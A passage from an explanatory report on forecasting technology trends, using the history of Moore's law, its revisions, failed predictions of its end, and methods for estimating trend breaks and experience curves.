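| Cleverness | about 100 times | 6.7 | 0.42 |
| Total | about 65,000 times | 16 | 1.0 |

Moore measured the first two factors and attributed the rest to cleverness, such as better ways of isolating components, which left less of the chip unused. He then considered whether each factor could keep contributing. Defects limited the size of chips, but manufacturers could keep reducing defects as long as it was profitable. The lines on chips were about 5 micrometres wide, and he saw no basic problem until they reached one micrometre or less.

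Moore thought that cleverness, unlike the other sources of growth, could contribute another factor of four at most, because the most complex chip in his data already had almost no wasted space. That chip was a charge-coupled device (CCD), a type of memory chip that packs its components side by side.

A factor of four is two doublings, which would take just under five years at the past rate. After that, only larger chips and finer lines would remain, together giving 0.58 doublings a year, or one every 21 months. Moore rounded this to two years and expected the new rate by the end of the decade.

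Tuomi objects that the CCD had only about 32,000 components on Moore's own graph, while the calculation assumes about 64,000. That is correct, but it only lowers the cleverness factor from about 100 to about 50. The forecast for the 1980s depends on the other two factors, so it stays the same.

### How the 1975 forecast turned out

Twenty years later, Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore’s Law*, reported that growth had slowed immediately instead of after five years. In 1975 he had known that Intel was about to announce a CCD memory four times as large and was working on one 16 times as large. Those chips would have kept the industry on the old trend for a while. But engineers then discovered that alpha particles from packaging materials could destroy stored bits. CCDs were especially sensitive, and the larger ones never became commercial products.

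Intel's release dates support his account. According to Tuomi, Intel released its first 16-kilobit DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, in 1975 and its first 64-kilobit DRAM in 1979. Capacity therefore doubled twice in four years, rather than four times as it would have at the old rate of one doubling a year.

Moore said in 1995 that he should have trusted his calculation and switched to the slower growth rate immediately. The next table extrapolates each possible choice from the 32,000-component chip of 1975 to 1995, when he expected a 64-megabit DRAM to go on sale.

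| Forecast | Doublings, 1975 to 1995 | Components in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly doubling continues | 20 | 34 billion |
| Yearly doubling until 1980, then every two years | 12.5 | 190 million |
| Larger chips and finer lines only | 11.7 | 105 million |
| Doubling every two years from 1975 | 10 | 34 million |
| 64-megabit DRAM | 12 | 134 million |

Extrapolating the long record would have given a number 256 times too high. Moore's published forecast, in the second row, was only half a doubling too high by 1995, but this was partly luck. The forecast had the slowdown starting too late and being too severe, and these two errors largely cancelled out. In 1979 it had been two doublings too high.

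The calculation based only on larger chips and finer lines was a third of a doubling too low. Both factors stayed close to their earlier trends for another twenty years, which is the strongest evidence in this history for splitting a trend into its causes.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* explains the 1975 revision differently. It says the original trend described dense chips such as memories, and Moore lowered the slope to reflect the processors that companies were then designing. Processors do have fewer transistors than memories, but a change of chip type cannot explain the slowdown, because the figures above compare only memory chips and their rate still fell from about 1 doubling a year to 0.6.

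### Eighteen months

Moore denied ever giving the most widely quoted doubling time, 18 months. According to an archived Wikipedia article, *Moore's law*, his Intel colleague David House predicted that performance would double in that time, because transistors were getting faster as well as more numerous. House's figure is 0.67 doublings a year. Growth in the number of transistors contributes 0.5 of that, and the remaining 0.17 corresponds to a doubling of speed every six years.

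People soon applied the 18-month figure to transistor counts. eWeek attributes that version to House himself, and Tuomi found it in the semiconductor industry's 2001 roadmap and an IBM press release. This version is badly wrong over long periods. Tuomi calculated that doubling every 18 months from Intel's first processor in 1971 would overshoot the 42 million transistors of the Pentium 4, released in 2000, by about 1.4 billion.

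Brenner (2001), in *More on Moore's Law*, noticed the same confusion in a physics magazine. The line on a graph doubled about every 26 months, but the caption described a quadrupling every three years, which is a doubling every 18 months.

Moore used two other figures in a 2003 conference speech. eWeek reported that he expected transistor density to double every three years, and that the number of instructions processors carried out per second had been doubling about every 20 months. Both are consistent with components doubling every two years, because density leaves out the growth in chip area, and processing speed also depends on how fast the transistors switch and how the processor uses them.

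### Two and a half years, then three

Around 2000, the industry's planners expected a slowdown. Brenner calculated that their 1999 roadmap implied a doubling time of about 2.5 years for processors over the following decade, and Tuomi reports that the 2001 edition used three years for its near-term processor forecasts. At these rates, processors would have gone from the Pentium 4's 42 million transistors to about 670 million and 420 million respectively by 2010, compared with 1.3 billion if the count doubled every two years. Laws notes that by 2010 both Intel and its rival AMD had processors with more than a billion transistors.

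The planners, like Moore in 1975, had technical reasons to expect slower growth, but they still announced the slowdown roughly a decade too early.

In July 2015 Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, told investors that the company's last two moves to a new manufacturing process had put its pace "closer to 2.5 years than two", according to the transcript of Intel's earnings call. Each new process was meant to fit about twice as many transistors into the same area, so the time between processes served as a doubling time. Krzanich was relying on only two intervals, but he also knew about the manufacturing problems behind them.

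eWeek's *Intel Confirms Delay in 10nm Processors to 2017* reported that Intel would still try to return to its old two-year rate. The company also planned to fill the gap with an extra product on the existing process, because customers had said that a predictable schedule mattered as much as the latest technology. Intel did not return to that rate. By July 2019 its two most recent generations had both arrived late, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Moore's Law Isn't Dead, But Needs a New and Broader Interpretation*.

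Pat Gelsinger, who became Intel's chief executive in 2021, at first insisted that the law was "alive and well" and that Intel could outpace it until at least 2031. In December 2023, the Tom's Hardware article *Intel's CEO says Moore's Law is slowing to a three-year cadence* quoted him as saying doubling was now "closer to every three years". Three months earlier, Intel's press kit *Moore’s Law* (2023) had still defined the law as a doubling every two years. Fortune (2024) wrote that the law was, strictly speaking, no longer valid because the number of transistors on a chip was not doubling every two years.

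As the pace slowed, Intel's executives also loosened the definition of Moore's law. PC Gamer's *Intel CEO Brian Krzanich says Moore's Law is alive and well* quotes Krzanich calling it "fundamentally a law of economics", about getting twice the transistors for the same cost. This version is arguably closer to Moore's 1965 article than the usual one, but it does not specify how long a doubling takes.

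Gelsinger promoted what Intel calls Moore's Law 2.0, which EMSNow's *Intel’s CEO says Moore’s Law is slowing to a three-year cadence* describes as a way to increase the number of transistors by combining chips in one package. A forecaster who switches from counting transistors per chip to counting them per package could therefore find faster growth even if the chips improved more slowly.

### Does the law only look accurate?

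Moore's law arguably seems accurate largely because people restated it whenever the industry changed. In 1965, chips competed with circuits wired together from separate parts, and Moore was interested in the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component. By 1975 he was counting components on the most complex chips. Memory chips then became the standard example, followed by processors, which some people measured by speed instead of transistor count. Each version worked for a while, and together they can look like a single law that has held since 1965.

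Moore's selection of data made growth look much more regular. His 1975 graph contains no chips from 1965 to 1968, when, he explained in 1979, the industry was not producing chips close to the possible limit. The best chips of those years would have fallen below the line. Tuomi adds that most of the Intel chips on Moore's 1979 graph were between one and three orders of magnitude below the limit the law described.

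This is fair criticism of the idea that one law has held for sixty years, but it doesn't apply equally to every restatement. Moore announced the two-year doubling before the slowdown appeared in the data, so he could have been wrong. Krzanich and Gelsinger described slowdowns that had already happened, so their figures may be accurate but are little evidence that anyone can predict a change of rate.

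Tuomi goes further and argues that the law was never valid. Most graphs show only selected chips, but he plotted every Intel processor up to the late 1990s, including cheaper and mobile versions. The doubling time was about 22 months in the first decade, 33 months after the introduction of the 386 in 1985, and 54 months for the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II.

He also shows that the trend line depends heavily on the date an analyst gives each chip. The 16-kilobit DRAM was available in 1976, but 1983 might be a better date judging by the number sold. Switching from one milestone to another for every chip moves the whole line sideways but has little effect on its slope. Mixing milestones can produce almost any slope.

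The main reply is that the number of components kept growing at close to the rate Moore forecast. In the Intel data that Tuomi uses, the leading processor went from 2,250 transistors in 1971 to 42 million in 2000, a doubling every 24.5 months. Doubling exactly every two years would have given about 52 million, an overestimate of 0.3 doublings over 29 years. Tuomi calculates a much slower rate for the 1990s, but that calculation includes many variants of existing designs and leaves out the Pentium 4. Between the first Pentium in 1993 and the Pentium 4, the leading processor's transistor count doubled every 22 months.

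His evidence of irregular growth is stronger. The Pentium II of 1997 had less than half the transistors that a two-year doubling would predict. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, also reject a single exponential. They found that the density of Intel processors from 1959 to 2013 fitted a curve with two S-shaped phases, each with a characteristic time of 9.5 years. Growth along such a curve speeds up and slows down, so a forecaster using only a few recent years of data could easily mistake the rate in one part of a phase for a new long-run rate.

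The futurist Ray Kurzweil disputed Tuomi's criticisms. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* suggests that some of the confusion came from Kurzweil's fairly loose use of the word "exponential". Tuomi tested for regular doubling and often did not find it. For a forecast, the size of the errors matters more than whether the doubling is regular.

### A hindcast on Intel processors

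A small hindcast using six well-known Intel processors, released six to eight years apart, can show whether the latest rate or the long-run rate would have given better forecasts.

| Processor | Year | Transistors | Doubling time since previous chip (months) | Rate (doublings per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4004 | 1971 | 2,300 | | |
| 8086 | 1978 | 29,000 | 23 | 0.52 |
| 386 | 1985 | 275,000 | 26 | 0.46 |
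| Pentium | 1993 | 3.1 million | 27 | 0.44 |
| Pentium 4 | 2000 | 42 million | 22 | 0.54 |
| Core 2 Duo | 2006 | 291 million | 26 | 0.47 |

Each forecast starts from the latest chip. In 1985, for example, transistor counts had doubled 0.46 times a year over the latest interval and 0.49 times a year over the whole record. Over the eight years to 1993, these rates give 3.7 and 3.9 doublings, or forecasts of 3.6 million and 4.2 million transistors. The next table adds forecasts that use Moore's doubling time of two years and House's of 18 months. Transistor counts are in millions.

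| Year | Actual | Latest interval | Whole record | Two years | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 11 |
| 2000 | 42 | 26 | 31 | 35 | 79 |
| 2006 | 291 | 390 | 320 | 340 | 670 |
| Typical error (doublings) | | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 1.4 |

The whole record gave better forecasts for 2000 and 2006 than the latest interval did, although the latest interval did better for 1993. The slowest interval came just before the fastest, and the rate then fell back towards the average. A forecast based on the latest interval would therefore have been too pessimistic if made in 1993 and too optimistic if made in 2000.

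Moore's two-year figure did slightly better than either, but three forecasts are far too few to rank methods with such similar errors. The 18-month figure was clearly worse. It overshot every time, by a factor of 1.9 to 3.6, because it describes performance.

The result depends on the choice of chips. Adding the Pentium II, which had 7.5 million transistors in 1997, splits the interval from 1993 to 2000 into two periods, with a doubling time of 38 months in the first and 14.5 months in the second. Most of the 42 million transistors on later Pentium 4 chips were cache, a small, fast memory that holds data the processor is likely to need soon. Intel had put part of the Pentium II's cache on separate chips in the same package and later moved it onto the processor. According to Tuomi, the same change raised the transistor count of the cheaper Celeron processor from 7.5 million to 19 million within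 a few months in 1998.

Intel could move the cache onto the processor only once. A forecaster who extended the 14.5-month doubling time from 2000 would have expected about 1.3 billion transistors in 2006, more than four times the actual number. Extending the rate for the whole record gave 320 million transistors. That rate would have changed very little, because it depends only on the first and last chips.

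### After 2010

The Computer History Museum's *2015* follows the largest commercial processors from the 4004 in 1971 to an Nvidia Titan with 8 billion transistors in 2015. The number of transistors grew by 41% a year over that period, almost exactly doubling every two years. A forecast for 2015 starting from the Core 2 Duo's 291 million transistors in 2006 would have been 5.3 billion using the growth rate over the latest interval, and 6.0 billion using the rate over the whole record up to then. Both are too low, so the museum's figures suggest that growth had sped up slightly by 2015, the year Krzanich announced a slowdown.

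The Titan, however, is a graphics processor, while the earlier chips are general-purpose processors. Graphics processors repeat the same small calculating units many times, which makes it easier to use a very large chip. Switching from one kind to the other adds a one-off jump, which makes the rate since 2006 look faster than it was for either kind alone. A forecaster interested in the largest chip of any type could reasonably include the jump, but a series of only general-purpose processors would be a better guide to Intel's own products.

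Intel's statements suggest that its doubling time was roughly 2.5 years from 2010 to 2015 and three years from then until 2023. That would give 4.7 doublings in 13 years, compared with 6.3 at the average rate from the 4004 to the Core 2 Duo. A forecast made in 2010 using this long-run rate would have been about three times too high by 2023. A forecast made in 2015 would have been about 1.4 times too high using a doubling time of 2.5 years, and 2.3 times too high using the long-run rate. The recent rate clearly did better here, although the comparison is approximate because it relies on round numbers from company executives.

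### How large the changes in rate were

Between 1971 and 2006, the doubling rate for Intel's leading processors typically changed by only about 0.07 doublings a year from one interval to the next, or 14% of the average rate. These changes could all be noise. If the true rate was constant, the typical yearly shock (K) estimated from the intervals is roughly 0.12 doublings, about a third of the value Farmer and Lafond found for transistor costs.

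The industry may have been unusually steady because companies planned around the law. In 2002 Craig Barrett, then Intel's chief executive, called it "a fundamental expectation that everybody at Intel buys into" (quoted by Laws). Tuomi rejects the idea that the law drove development and attributes the rapid progress to the industry's unusual economic conditions. Choosing well-known chips several years apart also hides much of the irregularity, as the Pentium II shows.

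The slowdown Krzanich announced in 2015, from 0.48 to 0.40 doublings a year, was about the same size as these ordinary changes. The test of two rates gives a ratio of about 1.5, well below the 1.96 threshold. With the three-year doubling time added, the average rate from 2010 to 2023 is 0.36 and the ratio is about 3.4, which is fairly strong evidence of a change. Krzanich did not have to wait for that evidence because he could see what was delaying Intel's factories.

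The change in 1975 was much larger. The rate for memory chips fell by 40%, or about 0.4 doublings a year. At that point both the long record and the most recent data were very poor guides, because the slowdown had not yet started.

A forecaster using this history to estimate D, the typical rate change in the formula for weighting two rates, would therefore find two very different values. From 1971 to 2006 the best value was close to zero, which favours the long record. In 1975 it was about 0.4, which would have given nearly all the weight to recent data once a few years of slower growth were available.

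## Predictions of the end of Moore's law

While the chip industry was restating the pace of Moore's law, engineers and physicists kept predicting that growth would stop. *Physics Today* wrote in 1992 that for two decades many observers had found it hard to believe that the pace could last much longer. The industry's own planners later complained, in a passage that *Looking to the Future* quotes, that new claims of the law's end had appeared every five to ten years since the 1980s.

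### Fifty years of predictions

A transistor is a switch in which a voltage on the gate lets current flow through a channel underneath. A thin layer of insulation, for decades made of silicon dioxide and known as the gate oxide, separates the gate from the channel. If the channel is too short, current gets through when the switch is off, and if the oxide is too thin, electrons leak through it. In *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics*, Hoeneisen and Mead (1972) calculated that a 2-volt transistor could be no shorter than about 0.4 micrometres, a tenth of the smallest then in production, and that the oxide could be no thinner than 5 nanometres. At the growth rate of the time, the industry would reach the limit within a decade.

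Other predictions concerned optical lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) reports that experts around 1978 put the limit of optical lithography at 1.4 micrometres and expected X-rays or electron beams to replace it before 1990. By 1994 they put the limit at 0.2 micrometres and expected a replacement within three or four years. Moore said in 1995 that he saw no way for conventional optics to get past 0.18 micrometres, though he admitted that some people had said the same about one micrometre.

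Around 1999 the gate oxide became the main worry. Paul Packan of Intel warned in *Science* that transistors would soon contain too few atoms to control, and The Register's *Intel admits founder's Law on its last legs* (1999) presented this as the coming end of Moore's law. Physicists at Bell Laboratories concluded that the oxide's minimum practical thickness was 1.2 nanometres, a result that *The end of the road for silicon?* (Schulz, 1999) discussed in *Nature*. A year later, *Solutions to CMOS scaling limits are appearing, conference hears* (Lammers, 2000) gave the limit as 1.5 nanometres.

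The industry's planning document, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), marked in red every target that nobody yet knew how to meet in manufacturing. Engineers called these targets red bricks, and the compilers of the 1999 edition warned that a "red brick wall" could block further progress by 2005. Burggraaf (2000), in *IEDM 1999 focused on CMOS solutions*, reported that the compilers expected trouble with oxides 1.0 to 1.5 nanometres thick from about 2005.

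Laszlo Kish, a physicist at Texas A&M University, argued in *End of Moore's law* (2002) that thermal noise, the random voltage that heat produces in any circuit, could end the growth within six to eight years. A National Academies report from about 2003 described a widespread belief that conventional scaling would end between 2010 and 2016. In 2005 Moore predicted that the law would last another 10 to 20 years, according to Semiconductor Engineering. The Register's *Moore's Law has ten years to run, predicts physicist* (2012) quoted the physicist Michio Kaku, who expected the law to collapse in about ten years. The last International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), in 2016, led to headlines such as *Transistors Will Stop Shrinking In 2021*.

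| Date | Who | Limit named | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Hoeneisen and Mead | Channel of 0.4 µm, oxide of 5 nm | Within a decade | Features of 35 nm and oxide of 1.2 nm by 2007 |
| About 1978 | Lithography experts | 1.4 µm with light | Replacement before 1990 | Replacement for the finest layers from about 2019 |
| 1994 | Lithography experts | 0.2 µm with light | Replacement by 1998 | The same |
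| 1995 | Gordon Moore | 0.18 µm with conventional optics | About 2001 | Optics continued far below 0.18 µm |
| 1999 | Paul Packan | Too few atoms to control | Soon | Transistors kept shrinking |
| 1999 | ITRS | Oxide of 1.0 to 1.5 nm | 2005 | Thinning stopped in 2003; new material in 2007 |
| 2002 | Laszlo Kish | Thermal noise | By 2010 | Clock speeds stalled by 2005 because of heat; component counts kept growing |
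| About 2003 | National Academies | Conventional scaling | 2010 to 2016 | New transistor materials in 2007 |
| 2005 | Gordon Moore | Fundamental limits | 2015 to 2025 | Slower growth, but no stop |
| 2012 | Michio Kaku | Silicon and the laws of physics | About 2022 | Slower growth, but no collapse |
| 2016 | ITRS | No economic reason to shrink further | 2021 | Denser processes in 2022 and 2025 |

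The error in years is easiest to compute for lithography, because a replacement eventually arrived. Chipmakers began using extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of about 13.5 nanometres, in volume around 2019, so the forecasts made in 1978 and 1994 were at least 29 and 21 years too early. Hogan reported in 2002 that the industry expected such machines by the end of that decade, which was nine years too early. Predictions that growth itself would stop have no end date to compare with, but Hoeneisen and Mead's was wrong by more than 40 years. The gate-oxide trouble came only two years sooner than the planners forecast.

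### Why light lasted so long

The 1978 limit for lithography came from a standard formula in optics:

smallest feature = process factor × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and the process factor depends on factors such as the light-sensitive coating on the silicon. Experts thought the wavelength could fall to 0.24 micrometres, the process factor was 1 and the aperture could not exceed 0.167. Those values give a minimum feature size of 1.44 micrometres.

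The limit on the aperture depended partly on what chipmakers would accept. A larger aperture reduces the depth of focus, the distance over which the image stays sharp:

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / aperture²

Chipmakers wanted this depth to be at least three times the size of the smallest feature. Combining the two formulas gives a maximum aperture of 0.5/3, or 0.167. As manufacturing improved, chipmakers accepted a depth equal to the smallest feature size, which allowed an aperture of 0.5 and features of 0.48 micrometres. Equipment makers had meanwhile moved from reflective lenses, whose apertures could hardly exceed 0.167, to refractive ones. Better coatings and process control then cut the process factor to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. The laboratory value lowers the limit to 0.24 micrometres.

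The formula remained correct, but the experts wrongly assumed that the values of their day were permanent. Henderson thinks they hardly noticed this assumption because years of small improvements to one design had made those values seem natural.

Improvements in optical lithography also raised the standard its rivals had to meet. Engineers had designed the first X-ray machines for features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, but by 1994 an X-ray machine needed to reach about 0.1 micrometres to be worth buying. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. According to SemiWiki, the effort rested mainly on the false assumption that light could not print features below 0.25 micrometres, and chipmakers later used light for the 14-nanometre generation. In *Optical lithography*, Ronse (2006) correctly expected light to remain the mainstream method for several more years.

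Hoeneisen and Mead's result has been used as a prediction, but they wrote that they were finding the limits of flat silicon transistors with silicon-dioxide insulation, not the ultimate limits of microelectronics. Some of their figures also depended on a safety margin they chose. They "arbitrarily" set the maximum electric field in the oxide at half the strength they considered clearly unsafe. Designers later accepted much thinner oxides and the leakage that came with them.

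### The gate oxide

The gate oxide shows how a correct warning about a material can become a wrong prediction about a trend. A gate controls its channel more strongly when the insulation between them stores more charge:

charge stored per volt ∝ dielectric constant / thickness

The dielectric constant, written k, measures how well a material concentrates an electric field. For silicon dioxide it is about 3.9, so for decades the only way to strengthen the gate was to make the silicon dioxide layer thinner. The layer shrank from about 100 nanometres in the late 1960s to 1.2 nanometres, or five atoms, in 2003. Electrons behave like waves, and at that thickness the waves extend past the far side of the layer, so some electrons leak through, an effect called tunnelling. *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007) reports that leakage at Intel grew about a hundredfold between its 2001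 and 2003 chips.

A layer made of a material with a higher k can be thicker without weakening the gate's control. Hafnium oxide compounds have a k six to eight times that of silicon dioxide, according to an estimate in Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium-based transistors* (2008). In principle, a layer of these compounds six times as thick gives the gate the same control, and far fewer electrons tunnel through it.

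Intel began looking for such a material in the mid-1990s, and for two years every candidate failed because charge became trapped in tiny gaps at the surface. Intel solved this by building up the layer one sheet of atoms at a time. The new transistors were still slow and hard to switch on, because vibrations in the hafnium layer disturbed the current and the layer bonded badly with the silicon gate. Replacing the gate with metal solved both problems. Intel had working transistors in mid-2003, committed to using them in its next generation of processors in late 2004, and launched the first of those processors in November 2007. Leakage through the gate fell by more than a factor of ten, while manufacturing costs rose by about 3%.

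The warnings of 1999 were therefore accurate about silicon dioxide. Intel stopped thinning it at 1.2 nanometres, the practical minimum that the Bell Laboratories physicists had given. But Moore's law did not end as a result. Packan himself, with his fellow Intel engineers Thompson and Bohr, named high-k materials as a necessary solution in *MOS Scaling*. The 2001 roadmap marked the oxide red from 2005 only until someone developed such a material, as Semiconductor Digest reported, but headlines tended to omit that condition.

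The oxide never really limited the number of transistors on a chip. Intel moved from its 90-nanometre generation to its 65-nanometre generation without thinning the oxide layer. Bohr and colleagues say they could also have made the 45-nanometre generation with the old materials, but the transistors would have worked little better than the previous generation's and used more power. A forecaster measuring performance might therefore have seen a break in the trend that would not have appeared in component counts.

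### Dennard scaling and clock speed

For clock speed, the rate at which a processor steps through its operations, the pessimists were right. Until the early 2000s smaller transistors could switch faster without making the chip hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the rule behind this in the early 1970s (Computer History Museum's *1974*), and it is now called Dennard scaling. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

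capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by a factor S. The table compares what happens if they also reduce the voltage by S with what happens if they leave it unchanged and run the chip as fast as its transistors allow.

| | Voltage falls by S | Voltage unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | 1/S | 1/S |
| Frequency | S | S² |
| Power per transistor | 1/S² | S |
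| Transistors per unit of area | S² | S² |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | S³ |

Halving a transistor's area shrinks its length and width by a factor S of about 1.4. If the voltage also falls, the chip runs 1.4 times as fast and gets no hotter. If the voltage stays constant, the heat per unit of area rises by a factor of 2.8 in one generation, which is the problem the National Academies' *Computers of the Future* describes. Designers can limit the heat by holding down the frequency, but then they give up the gain in speed.

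Voltages fell for a long time, and the drop from 5 volts to 1 reduced power 25-fold by itself, according to Keast (2006). Keast expected voltage to fall only by another half over the next 15 years, whereas Dennard scaling would have required a roughly 13-fold cut if transistor area kept halving every two years. The obstacle was leakage, the current that passes through a transistor when it is off. A lower supply voltage requires a transistor that turns on at a lower voltage, and such a transistor leaks more. Bohr and colleagues report that getting about 30% more current in each generation had typically meant tripling this leakage.

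Clock speeds had been doubling about every two years. Kahng (2002) shows that the 2001 roadmap assumed a slower doubling, every three years until 2010, which would have raised speeds from 1.7 gigahertz (GHz) to about 14 GHz. Intel also talked in those years of reaching 10 GHz, but it cancelled a planned 4 GHz processor in 2004, and its fastest desktop chips of 2010 ran at about 3.5 GHz, two doublings below the roadmap. Kahng also included a more pessimistic scenario with no design innovation, in which speeds doubled every four years until 2005 and every six years after that. Its figure for 2005, 3.4 GHz, was close, but it implied about 6 GHz in 2010 because it still assumed that the trend would slow down rather than stop.

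Keast blamed the stall on the gate oxide. The oxide seems to have been at most part of the cause, since clock speeds did not start rising again after Intel replaced it in 2007. Kish deserves some credit for applying his argument to clock frequency as well as memory size. The argument assumed that designers would lower the voltage to limit heat until noise swamped the signal. Designers instead kept the voltage up to avoid the noise, and sacrificed clock speed. Kish was less accurate about chip size. Kish and Li (2005), in *Why did Intel fail with 60 nanometers?*, wrote that Intel had failed at 65 nanometres, but that generation was in common use by 2007.

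The stall soon affected ordinary programs. In the sixth edition of their textbook *Computer Architecture*, John Hennessy and David Patterson divide the growth in single-processor performance, as measured by standard test programs, into periods.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Rate (doublings per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 to 2003 | 52% | 1.7 | 0.60 |
| 2003 to 2011 | 23% | 3.3 | 0.30 |
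| 2011 to 2015 | 12% | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| 2015 to 2018 | 3.5% | 20 | 0.05 |

Each step cut the rate by about half or more, while transistor counts went on doubling every two to three years. Manufacturers spent many of the extra transistors on more processor cores. Intel's first 45-nanometre chip came with two cores and 410 million transistors or with four cores and 820 million. The four-core version has twice as many transistors, but a program that can use only one core gains almost nothing from it. The growth rate relevant to such a program had dropped in 2003.

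### Has Moore's law ended?

Whether Moore's law has ended depends on how it is defined. By Intel's own account, its pace has slowed, so the law has ended there if it means a doubling every two years. Under the looser definition that chips keep getting denser, it continues. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, started volume production of a new generation in 2022 and another in 2025. The ITRS took this broader view, arguing that when one method of scaling ended, another took over. That describes the history fairly, but a law that allows any method and any pace can hardly be wrong, and it is no use for predicting dates.

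Cost per transistor is closest to what Moore wrote about in 1965, and he came to expect that money would limit progress at least as much as physics. In 1995 he noted that a typical piece of manufacturing equipment had cost $12,000 in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million, a doubling about every three years. Around 2001 the industry still projected that the cost per transistor would fall by about 18% a year, according to a National Academies report. At that rate it halves every three and a half years, already much more slowly than the number of transistors was doubling.

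Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, declared Moore's law dead in 2022, saying that the same money no longer bought twice the performance on the old schedule. In January 2025 he told TechCrunch that Nvidia's systems were improving much faster than Moore's law and that its AI chips were a thousand times better than ten years earlier, which is a doubling about every year. The statements are compatible because the first concerned what manufacturing alone delivers for a given price, while the gains he described in 2025 came from designing chips, systems and software together. Both times, Huang was talking about products his company sells.

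A forecaster can avoid most of this dispute by first stating which quantity they are forecasting. Someone planning a data centre might need performance per dollar or per watt, and neither has to follow the transistor count. Similarly, SemiWiki notes that speed now depends more on the wires between transistors than on the transistors themselves.

### What false alarms are worth

The table of predictions is a biased sample. People remember and quote failed predictions of the end because they are amusing, and Henderson studied optical lithography because it had outlasted forecasts of its end. Correct warnings tend to disappear from the record. The slowdown Moore predicted in 1975 became the new version of the law, and the end of the silicon-dioxide gate is remembered as the successful switch to hafnium. Accurate optimistic predictions are forgotten too. *Noise threatens Moore's Law* (Dumé, 2002)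 mentions in passing that some experts expected the law to last another two decades, and for transistor counts they were not far off. The share of failures in the table is therefore weak evidence of how often such warnings are wrong.

The presence of a warning helps predict a break only if warnings are more common shortly before breaks than at other times. In this industry they seem to have been almost constant. The ITRS usually showed red areas within five years' reach. James Meindl, an engineering professor at Georgia Tech, called the red brick wall "pretty serious", then added that this had generally been the case (SpaceNews). A warning that is always present gives no reason to raise the estimated probability of a break, though its past failures don't reduce that probability to zero. Forecasters then have only the ordinary frequency of breaks to go on, unless the warning contains something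 specific, such as Moore's calculation in 1975 that one source of growth was nearly used up.

That frequency can be estimated from the record. Let a break be a lasting fall of at least a fifth in the rate. Component counts had two between 1959 and 2023, one in 1975 and one after 2010, so

yearly chance of a break = 2 breaks / 64 years = 3.1%

If breaks occur independently of each other, the 95% interval for the yearly chance of a break runs from 0.4% to 11%. The chance of at least one break in the next ten years is then about 27%, but it could be from 4% to 68%. Clock speed gives a similar figure, with one break in about 35 years. Component growth has not stopped completely in 64 years, but that record still allows a yearly chance of a stop of up to 4.6% at the 95% level. At that rate, the chance of a stop within 20 years would be 61%, so even though every past prediction of a stop has been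 wrong, that record is weak evidence about the distant future.

To use the yearly chance p in a forecast, the forecaster also needs a rate for after the break. Allowing for one break at most,

expected rate in year h = lower rate + (1 − p)^h × (current rate − lower rate)

This is the damped trend again, with φ equal to 1 − p. In 2010 a forecaster would have known of one break in 51 years, which had cut the rate of doubling by 40%. That implies about a 2% chance of a break each year. The long-run rate gave 6.3 doublings by 2023. Allowing for another break lowers the expected number only to 6.0, but it adds a 23% chance of a lower outcome, down to 3.8 doublings if the break came immediately. The actual number was about 4.7. The adjustment would hardly have improved the central forecast, but it would have given a plan some protection against the slowdown.

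The yearly chance of a break estimated from Moore's law is probably too low for a younger trend. Moore's law is famous because it lasted, and few people compile histories of trends that broke after five years. Breaks may also depend on progress rather than time, if each doubling uses up some of the available improvements. Component counts doubled about 36 times between 1959 and 2023, so two breaks in that period imply a 5.6% chance of a break per doubling. For a technology that doubles four times a year and has ten doublings to go, the yearly rate gives a 92% chance of completing them without a break, while the rate per doubling gives 56%.

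## Whether the cause of a faster rate will last

A forecaster who knows what is driving a trend can do better than assume a general yearly chance of a break. To find the cause, the forecaster can split growth into its inputs, see which of them sped up, and estimate how much more that input can contribute. Moore did this in 1975, when he worked out that cleverness in circuit design could contribute only another factor of four.

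### Splitting growth into inputs

When a technology depends on several inputs that multiply together, its rate is a weighted sum of their rates:

rate = e₁ × rate of input 1 + e₂ × rate of input 2 + …

Each weight e, which economists call an elasticity, is the number of doublings of output produced by one doubling of the input. In Moore's calculation every weight was 1, because twice the chip area holds twice the components. A research budget usually has a weight below 1, and the forecaster has to estimate it from data that may cover as short a period as the trend.

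An input explains a faster rate only if it has started growing faster or now affects the trend more. If spending has doubled every year for a decade and its effect hasn't changed, it has added the same amount to the trend's growth rate each year, so something else must have caused a recent speed-up.

If the input has a limit, the time left is

years left = log₂(limit / present level) / doublings of the input per year

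Suppose the technology in the running example went from 2 doublings a year to 4 because developers began doubling their spending twice a year, with a weight of 1, meaning that each doubling of spending adds one doubling of the technology. They now spend $10 million on each project and would never spend more than $1 billion. Spending can therefore double 6.6 more times, which takes 3.3 years, and then the technology returns to 2 doublings a year. Over five years it gains 16.6 doublings, compared with 20 if the fast rate lasted throughout and 10 if it ended immediately.

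A rough estimate of the limit is enough. A tenfold error in it would shift the end of the fast growth by only 20 months.

### Experience curves

The best-studied model of this kind is Wright's law, also known as the experience curve, whose single input is the total number of units ever produced:

log₂(cost) = constant + ω × log₂(cumulative production)

The slope ω (omega) is negative, and it equals −0.32 if cost falls by 20% each time cumulative production doubles. At that slope, a product whose cumulative production doubles every year halves in cost about every three years. If cumulative production doubles every six months instead, the cost halves about every 19 months, and how long that can last depends on how long production can keep up that pace.

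Suppose annual output has doubled every year for a long time and then levels off. At that point, the total ever produced is about twice the latest year's output, so the total takes two years to double, then four, then eight. The cost keeps falling, but more and more slowly. Someone extrapolating the old cost trend over time would miss this slowdown.

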